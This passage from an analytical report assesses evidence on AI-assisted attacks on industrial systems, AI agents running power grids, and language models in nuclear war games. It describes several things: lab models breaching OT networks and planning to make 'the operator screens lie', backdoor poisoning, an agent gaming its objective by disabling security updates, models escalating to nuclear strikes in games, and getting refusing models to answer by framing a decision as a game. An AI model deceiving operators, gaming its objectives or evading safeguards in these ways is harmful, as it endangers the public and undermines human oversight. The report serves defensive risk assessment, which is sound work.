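The result is good evidence that the model can complete the range, but not reliably. It does not show whether the model succeeds one time in ten or one time in two. The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. On The Last Ones, the success rate rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison out of four. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 successes in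 10 on the same range, while AISI's May figures give 3 in 10, a difference of ten percentage points from one extra success.

An attacker may not need a high success rate. Even at the bottom of the interval, someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At a 30% success rate, the chance would be 97%. Both figures hold only if nobody notices the earlier failures, which is a safe assumption in a test range without defenders but a poor one in a plant that monitors its network.

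The interval accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for the differences between Cooling Tower and a real plant, which would remain even after thousands more runs on the same range.

### Real industrial equipment

Booz Allen's test came closer to a real plant. The company built a stand-in for a factory in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of IT and OT devices in separate network zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* says the devices included real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The laboratory also had a SCADA platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) ("Booz Allen warns of very fast AI attacks on industrial systems") dates the study to 6 October and describes its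 findings as preliminary.

The testers gave the models much less information than Frenos did: the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents or OT guidance. The models reached all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

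The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, a model's first attempt to change the operators' displays had no effect, but it identified the cause and succeeded on a later try. It found that one gateway already had trusted connections to 14 OT devices, including every controller it had identified, and wrote that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, rightly points out that the model only inferred this capability. Booz Allen did not show a false reading deceiving a real operator. But in the 2003 blackout, which involved no attacker, operators went on trusting their screens long after they had stopped updating.

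A person had to approve each step that would have a physical effect. InfoCom and Eurasia Review add that the same rule applied to every exploit, meaning the use of a security flaw to gain access or control. The rule kept the laboratory safe but makes the results harder to interpret. An experienced engineer reviewing a model's proposals may stop the clumsy ones, which an attacker with no experience of industrial systems could not do. Waiting for approval could also have slowed the models. The test is therefore evidence of what AI can do under expert supervision, but only indirect evidence of what it would do alone or for a novice.

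Firewalls, network separation and protective software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, or flagged them as unusual. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control, which meant only a person at the machine could start it. The models often found another way to proceed, but doing so takes time, and a plant that monitors its network can use that time to respond.

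The models mainly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, which many industrial devices accept without checking who sent them. A skilled engineer could have done the same. As at Monterrey, AI reduced the time and expertise needed but did not produce a new kind of attack. The defences are therefore familiar too. For example, a utility that replaces its default passwords removes one of the methods that worked in the laboratory.

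The test shows that current models, with a person approving their actions, can get from a network connection to moving machinery. Reaching all eight objectives does not amount to a 100% success rate, because they were different tasks that Booz Allen chose, and reaching each one once does not show how often a model would do it again. Physical harm from an AI-assisted attack was already an uncertain risk. The test provides much better documentation of how it could happen, but not of how often such attacks happen.

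### Commercial interests and unnamed models

Booz Allen sells protection against the kind of attack it tested. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes an earlier company report on 18 American and Chinese models. That report concluded that a leading model could carry out an intrusion from first access to full control of a network without human direction. Booz Allen introduced a product called Vellox Labs Guile alongside the report, and said its methods for countering AI had cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. Frenos sells simulated attacks on OT, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

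A company in this position gains if customers believe both that the danger is great and that its product works. Its interest in showing that the product works can lead to results quite different from Booz Allen's. PacketViper's *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026), a press release from a firm that sells defences for industrial networks, announced that its product had stopped AI agents in all four runs of a test. Even if the runs were fair and independent, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

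Some of the findings run against the companies' interests, which makes them more credible. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that in Booz Allen's earlier test, models did very well at exploiting a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software. The article also describes a model that declined a task because it had no login details, while a closely related model tuned for security work carried it out. Refusals in one setting are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another, which is another reason to treat Frenos's low scores with caution.

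Frenos did not name the models, and neither did Booz Allen in its October test. Withholding the names avoids telling criminals which product to choose, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the work and anyone from checking whether a developer has since improved its safeguards. A committee could ask for the names in confidence. It could also give more weight to AISI, which names the models, publishes its failures and has no security product to sell. However, AISI also has an interest in showing that its tests are necessary.

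Public laboratories could repeat the industrial tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a facility the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology (OT). Such a laboratory could choose its own objectives and record every failed run.

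### From laboratory success to real-world probability

To estimate how often AI-assisted attacks would damage real plants, one has to consider everything that must go right for the attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

- the model produces a workable plan with a probability of 0.9;
- given a workable plan, the attacker gets access to the plant's network with a probability of 0.1;
- given access, the attacker can execute the plan with a probability of 0.3;
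- given execution, nobody detects the attack in time with a probability of 0.5;
- given all of that, the attack has a harmful physical effect with a probability of 0.2.

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. To find the chance that the whole attack succeeds, one multiplies them:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0027, or 0.27%

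The headline figure of 90% has shrunk to a chance of about one in 370 per attempt. But 1,000 independent attempts would produce an average of 2.7 successes, with about a 93% chance of at least one, and 10,000 attempts would produce an average of 27. A low probability per attempt is therefore reassuring only if there are few attempts, and cheap AI could increase their number. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 in model fees.

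Changing the links one at a time shows where better models or weaker defences would matter most:

| Change to the invented figures | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 2.7 |
| Planning becomes perfect (0.9 to 1) | 0.30% | 3.0 |
| Missed detection becomes more likely (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.49% | 4.9 |
| Access becomes easier (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.81% | 8.1 |
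| Both access and missed detection change as above | 1.46% | 14.6 |
| Access becomes ten times harder (0.1 to 0.01) | 0.027% | 0.27 |

Once models plan well, further improvement in planning adds little to the total risk. Halving attackers' chance of getting into the network halves that risk, however good the model is.

The evidence for the real values is uneven. Frenos measured planning, with information about the target supplied. AISI and Booz Allen measured execution in test environments they had built themselves. Dragos' *Launched*, which introduces the company's 2026 review of OT security, gives some figures on access and detection from its work with clients. Dragos found poor separation between IT and OT in 81% of its assessments and adequate monitoring of OT networks in only 46%. In 56% of its penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, the testers misused ordinary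 administrative tools without triggering an alert. The testers were not AI agents, and Dragos' clients may be better or worse protected than other organisations.

Evidence on whether models can avoid detection is scarcer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in several skills but scored almost the same at evasion (52% against 51%). The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI has said it will build test ranges that do. Until testers publish results from such tests, estimates of how well models avoid detection are largely guesswork. Faster execution also makes detection less useful, because a defender who needs an hour to respond will be too late to stop an attack that takes 16 minutes.

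Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory is a physical effect, but harm at a real plant depends on the plant's safety equipment. That equipment can reduce the probability of harm to nearly zero, however capable the model is.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be if many plants share a supplier. The expected number of successes can still be 2.7, but most years would have few or none and an occasional year would have many.

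All of these values can change quickly. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own, according to Help Net Security. He expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The number of attempts may then rise and become harder to count, because developers cannot monitor downloaded models. Haigh advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it is probably out of date.

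## Tests of AI used to run infrastructure

Operators also use AI to run the systems that attackers target. Predictive models have forecast demand and flagged unusual readings for many years, and researchers are now testing whether language models can diagnose faults on a power grid and choose how to fix them. They run these tests on simulated networks, so the results are better evidence of how AI could fail in a control room than of how often it fails there.

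### Forecasts, advice and commands

When preparing the CSET workshop, Crichton, Ji and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT) in federal reports up to 2024 (*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, 2024). They attributed the limited use of AI in OT partly to fear of causing errors. A year later, CISA and its partners still described predictive models as the usual kind of AI on the plant floor, and language models as business tools that might use data exported from the plant. But in the 2026 SANS survey, about a quarter of the AI deployments already operating in plants could send data or commands back to control systems.

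An invented example shows why that connection matters. A city gets power through two lines, each limited to 600 megawatts (MW), and from a local power station that produces 200 MW. A repair crew wants to disconnect one line this evening. A forecasting model predicts peak demand of 750 MW, which would put 550 MW on the remaining line. But the model has never processed data from a heatwave this early in the year. Demand will reach 900 MW, so the remaining line would have to carry 700 MW, 17% above its limit.

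If the AI only makes forecasts, planners have hours to catch a mistake. They can compare the afternoon's demand with the forecast, or get a second forecast made with a different method.

If an AI assistant also advises the operator to release the line, the operator may have only minutes to decide. The operator can check the advice by simulating the network, but a simulation that uses the same 750 MW forecast will also show 550 MW on the line and appear to confirm the advice. Running the simulation again with demand 20% higher would expose the problem.

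If the AI issues the command itself, nobody reviews the decision before the switch opens. A fixed rule outside the AI could block the command when there is too little spare capacity, but a rule that checks only current demand would miss a peak two hours away. When that peak overloaded the line, a protective relay would disconnect it, which would save the line but cut the city off from its outside supply. Unlike a dosing pump, which can usually stop safely for a while, a grid cannot stop without causing a blackout. CISA advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

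### Unfamiliar conditions

In the example, the forecast fails because the weather is unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers have begun to test language models on a range of grid faults. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses a fault on a simulated network, tries a repair and checks the result with power-flow software. The test has 13 preset scenarios for each network: four in which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, three with voltages more than 5% from normal, three with overloaded lines, two with lost equipment, and one with no disturbance. A repair counts as complete only if every violation disappears.

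Thirteen scenarios are a sensible start, but the designers chose them in advance, and the worst surprises tend to come from conditions nobody thought to include. With so few scenarios, an agent that repaired all 13 could still have a true success rate as low as 75%, even if they were a random sample of real faults.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter check, in which a hidden evaluator recalculates the physics instead of relying on the agent's report. The agents search for pairs of equipment failures that would overload a standard test network with 39 junctions. Its 46 lines and transformers make 1,035 possible pairs, and each agent has a limited budget for checking them. The study compared four language-model agents with ordinary scripted programs. This matters to a utility because, if a script does the job as well, there is little reason to accept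 the new ways a language model can fail. The trial is still some way from a real control room because it uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, which was the problem in three of GridDebugAgent's 13 scenarios.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that its system of cooperating agents fixed violations better than the methods it was compared with, and that it handled several violations at once, including some caused by simulated cyberattacks. The paper presents the system as exploratory rather than ready for use.

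None of these set-ups isolates the effect of unfamiliar conditions. To measure it, researchers would leave some conditions, such as early heatwaves, out of a system's training data. They would then compare its error rate in those conditions with its usual rate, and do the same for the method it would replace. The existing method may also get worse in a heatwave, so a utility needs to know the difference between the two increases in error.

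### False readings and corrupted records

Even a well-trained model will give bad advice if its sensor readings are false. Engineers have long checked readings against one another to catch such errors. If 100 MW flows into a junction and the meters on the outgoing lines add up to 60 MW, at least one meter must be wrong. The check fails when the false readings are consistent with each other.

Some designs for grid agents add a safety gate, a separate check that approves or blocks each command. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews a series of earlier systems, including one that tests commands on a simplified digital copy of the grid and another that stops an agent from bypassing approvals. It points out a weakness in how researchers tested them. None of the tests corrupted the evidence that both the agent and its gate relied on, so good results hold only when that evidence has not been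 corrupted.

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of unsafe commands will together miss only one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same meter and its reading is false, they may all approve every command that the reading makes look safe.

Attackers can also deceive an AI system through messages. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites NRT-Bench, an experiment in a simulated nuclear control room operated by teams of language models. Over several rounds of conversation, testers playing attackers got the teams to lose critical safety functions. The operators were all language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about control rooms where people make the decisions.

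Corrupted training data is harder to find than a false reading because the fault is inside the model. Thapa and colleagues describe how an attacker could add malicious examples to the data so that a model misbehaves only in particular circumstances. The model may pass every standard test that does not include those circumstances. If they arise in one in 10,000 operating situations, a test of 1,000 situations chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing them. An engineer would need to test about 30,000 situations to have a 95% chance of including them at least once.

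Reference data is what a system looks up while it works, such as manuals, fault reports and maps of the network. If this data is wrong, even a sound model can give dangerous advice, much as the targeting software did with the outdated record of the school at Minab. Corrupted reference data is usually easier to fix than a corrupted model, because staff can replace a bad manual in minutes, while a utility may have to wait for its supplier to retrain a model.

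### Objectives that leave something out

An AI system can also do harm by doing exactly what its designers asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, and it closely resembles the reward hacking that OpenAI found in its own agents.

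On a grid, the danger comes from combining cost and safety in a single score. Suppose a control program loses one point for every $1,000 spent on generation and ten points for every overloaded line. If overloading a line would save $15,000, the program gains five points by doing so. Raising the penalty to 20 points corrects this case, but not one in which the saving is $25,000.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) proposes a program that learns by trial and error how to reconfigure a power grid, and that scores each action's economic reward separately from its effect on safety. A language model then reviews actions that wasted money or raised the risk, and suggests better ones for the program to learn from. Separate scores make the trade-off between money and safety visible, but the safety score can cover only the hazards its designers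 thought of, and the language model's suggestions may be wrong. A fixed safety limit that the program cannot trade against money is easier to trust, though cruder.

All four failure modes are uncertain risks, because simulations cannot show how often they would occur in working plants.

### The CSIRO review

In an August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explain why results like these are hard to apply. They screened 250 documents, kept 226, and sorted the risks into five dimensions. For each dimension, they identified a gap between what researchers tend to assume and what operators face.

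| Dimension | What it covers | Typical research assumption | Operators' situation | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities for attackers and defenders | AI works at full speed in a controlled setting | Staff must validate and approve actions | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | Researchers can inspect the model and its data | Vendors control them and reveal little | 65 |
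| Cross-system propagation | The spread of failures between systems | The system has clear boundaries | It depends on other sectors and shared components | 23 |
| Control authority | Whether people keep effective control | A person oversees the AI | That person needs a practical way to override it | 40 |
| Response capacity | The ability to detect, contain and recover | Skilled staff and good tools are available | Many organisations still have to develop them | 35 |

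A source can count towards several dimensions. The counts show what researchers have written about, not how often anything happens, and the paper warns against reading them as a measure of importance. Only about a tenth of the documents cover how failures spread between systems, which the paper acknowledges is difficult to observe.

In the review's hypothetical example of a grid assistant fed corrupted information, the harm continues after the operator accepts the assistant's advice. The unsafe switching action stresses neighbouring systems, other software reuses the same false information, and recovery is slow because it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator should deal with the problem. According to the review, a specialist who classed the case as "data poisoning" and recommended better checks on documents would miss the other points where someone could have limited the damage,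 such as the assistant's authority, the operator's fallback procedure and the contract with the vendor. The argument is persuasive for planning, but an invented case cannot show which of these points matters most.

The paper's finding about research assumptions matters in practice because some defences require full access to the model, frequent retraining or intrusive tests. These are of little use to a water company that cannot inspect its vendor's model or stop its pumps. The paper also recommends that researchers measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, as well as the detector's accuracy. A detector that sounds an alarm within a second will not help much if staff need 20 minutes to confirm it and the damage is done in five.

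The finding rests on the researchers' reading of the literature. They chose the five dimensions before coding the sources, and acknowledge that this may have led them to overlook risks that did not fit. They did not calculate what share of studies makes each assumption, so "often" is a judgement.

### Safeguards in official guidance

The agencies' advice on AI in OT overlaps a great deal with their advice on AI agents, and both documents start by limiting what the AI may do. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so the AI has no standing connection into the plant. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and the minimum access each task requires. They say that system designers or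 operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

Independent checks add another layer of protection. CISA suggests safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors, and wants staff to learn to verify an AI's output by other means, including their own senses. The guidance on agents also recommends that agents check one another's work and that several of them approve actions with moderate stakes. But a second agent adds little protection if it relies on the same false meter reading as the first, so the guidance's instruction that operators confirm critical facts against multiple sources is more important.

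If the AI fails, CISA wants the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before that happens. An Australian government standard for public agencies, described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. A utility can reload the previous day's software settings in minutes, but doing so does not reverse physical effects, such as unsafe water having already reached people's taps.

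The last safeguard is to introduce AI in stages. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that use real hardware but do not serve customers, and only then in live operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually and reducing them after failures. They concede that evaluation methods are immature, since results can change with small differences in wording and agents may behave differently when they are being tested. Operators in sectors such as energy and water also have few opportunities to take equipment out of service for a test.

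### Whether the safeguards work and what they cost

Neither guidance document gives figures for how much its safeguards reduce risk or what they cost, and CISA states that following its advice is voluntary. The best evidence for some of the safeguards comes from cases involving attackers, not an operator's own AI making a mistake. Utilities that could run equipment by hand coped better with the attacks of July 2026, which supports manual fallback. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a motor set to local control would not start remotely, which supports physical limits on remote control.

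The drawbacks of requiring human approval are easier to describe than to measure. Some control tasks require a response within half a second, according to a source that Thapa and colleagues cite, and no person can approve an action that quickly. People can check slower decisions, but this takes staff time. If an AI system makes 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all takes 20 hours, or the whole shift for two and a half people. A utility with one operator on duty would have to reduce the number of recommendations or accept that most won't be checked properly.

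Manual fallback also has a running cost. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so a utility has to keep paying for them to practise. The guidance on agents tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency gains, and to consider whether they could eliminate a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

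Claims about the benefits of AI also need evidence. CISA gives a fictional assessment of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The project's targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs are not evidence of real results. The only risk the assessment names is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a failure the system misses could do more harm.

A utility could collect much of the missing evidence before it gave an AI system any control. For a year, the system would make recommendations that nobody acted on, while staff recorded what it advised, what the operators did and which proved better. The utility could then compare the error rates of the AI and the people it might replace under the same conditions. The method is cheap and safe, but a year without a heatwave would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles one.

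## War games and experiments on human judgement

A utility can test an AI system for a year, but a government cannot test one in a real nuclear crisis, because such crises are rare and too dangerous to create. Researchers therefore use war games, in which players act as national leaders in an invented crisis. In some recent games, language models have played every role. Other experiments measure how readily people accept a machine's advice. Because bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, a committee needs both kinds of evidence.

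### How a language model plays a war game

An early example comes from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They invented eight countries, gave each a history and goals loosely based on a real one, and had the same language model play all eight. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, the model playing a country read a description of the world, wrote some private reasoning and chose from 27 permitted actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. It could take up to three actions a turn, besides sending messages. Another model then described the consequences.

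The researchers scored the games by giving points to each type of action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country that de-escalates once, postures once and escalates once without violence scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14 for the day. Thirty acts of de-escalation would offset one nuclear strike. Other researchers could reasonably choose different point values.

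Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. No model showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the course of a game, and GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, and the reason in its output for one of them was "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

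A model can have a lower average score than another and still take worse actions. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without a single violent action. Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model, averaged 4.4 because it took far fewer actions overall, but it sometimes used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. A committee that sees an average score should also ask how often the model took the worst actions.

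### Payne's nuclear crises

Two years later, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ from the signal. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side could see the other's choice for that turn. The program had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts.

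Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

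No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, including threats, and 18% of the time after the actual use of a nuclear weapon. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) mistakenly gives the 25% as the rate after nuclear use.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. One of the six sides it played without a deadline used tactical nuclear weapons, as did all eight it played with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was in games with them.

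### How the headlines differ from the results

King's College London's summary of Payne's war games, *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of them. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts actions instead of games and finds that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical nuclear strike or anything more severe at most 11% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a model that took such an action at random on 11% of its turns would do so at least once in about 84% of games of that length.

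The critique's point about the program's accidents is stronger. Two of the three all-out wars began when the program replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne explains this in his main text, although he writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. According to the critique, the study's figures for lesser nuclear use also include accidents. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the paper as more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it.

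That leaves one deliberate choice of all-out war among the 42 sides, made by Gemini. If the sides were independent, the true rate of such choices could be from under 0.1% to about 13%. The study is much better evidence that these models will use tactical nuclear weapons in a game of this kind.

Later work has not settled how far the results depend on the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a simpler contest between two fictional countries, in which only the model's country has nuclear weapons and it wins if it launches. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military planner might therefore get an answer from models that would otherwise refuse by describing a real decision as an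 exercise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

A model's tendency to escalate is hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same situation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares 48 teams of people with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams in the same crisis. The 214 participants had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats confront a US carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended when the Americans should open fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and planned a response.

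Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequencies on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with just 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed quite large differences. The count also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches but was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese vessels.

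All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon select targets automatically. After a de-escalatory first move, the experts turned aggressive 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. GPT-4's figure is well within the experts' margin of error, but GPT-4o's is above it.

The simulated teams differed from the human teams more in their discussions than in their decisions. The simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the actions the team chose. Planners should therefore be wary of using these models to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

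OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. Payne's study covers some newer ones, but it had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether the gap between models and experts has narrowed.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, a task similar to that of the Patriot crews in 2003. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they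 described its source as thoroughly tested.

People with a little background in AI relied on it most. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

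A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

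Both groups also kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45% of trials, so on this task they ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Ignoring correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the USS Vincennes' combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets had scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but not for every other difference between army cadets and other students. The cadets were also much more likely to change their answers when the survey described an adviser as thoroughly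 tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a contractor's exaggerated claims about testing could lead users to rely too much on its product.

More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. To use invented figures, suppose that a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch 90% of the errors, so errors get through in 1% of cases. If engineers cut the system's error rate tenfold, to 1%, but operators come to trust it so much that they catch only half of the errors, the rate at which errors get through only halves, to 0.5%.

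Neither experiment tested intelligence analysts, and some of the advice was only labelled as coming from a "human analyst". An analyst may have days to weigh conflicting reports, but often has no picture to check the answer against. The results are therefore better evidence about people who identify targets quickly than about people who prepare intelligence assessments.

### Applying the results to a real crisis

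The experiments lack the stakes of a real crisis, in which a leader may expect to lose family, country and life. A model loses nothing in a simulation. The experts in the Taiwan game faced no real consequences either, so a model that matched their choices might still decide differently from a government.

The design of a game can also encourage escalation. Each of Payne's games ended with a winner, so a model that made concessions risked losing, which may partly explain its refusal to concede. Leaders in a real crisis can agree on a compromise that both sides present as a success. Rivera and colleagues accept that the wording of their prompts probably affected their results, and describe their study as a proof of concept.

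The strongest objection is that no state is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but a model can influence a decision without formal authority. Staff might use one to summarise intelligence, draft options or predict an adversary's reaction, and a leader with only minutes to decide would have little time to look beyond the model's output. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on a model's advice may carry it out with so little thought that the model effectively makes the decision.

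Payne's games show how such advice could mislead. In one, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh of twelve turns and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". It predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A leader who relied on a similar forecast might be unprepared if an opponent facing defeat escalated further than predicted.

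These studies do not measure how much a model's advice would change a leader's decision. Researchers could test this by giving a model's advice to randomly chosen teams of officials and comparing their choices with those of teams without it. The 8% estimate for cadets does not measure this either, because it comes from a quick visual task with nothing at stake. Automation bias in identifying targets is therefore an uncertain risk, and a nuclear war that begins with a model's advice remains a speculative one.

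Language models may also help to prevent a war. Lamparth and colleagues point out that governments could use the models to try out many more scenarios and ways of avoiding unintended escalation than human war games allow. Planners would still have to check the most promising results with human players.

### Commitments on human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, had made no comparable public commitment by then.

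Members of Congress have also tried to write human control into law. Rivera and colleagues mention a 2023 bill that would have required human oversight of US nuclear launch decisions. Congress did not pass it, but its defence act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

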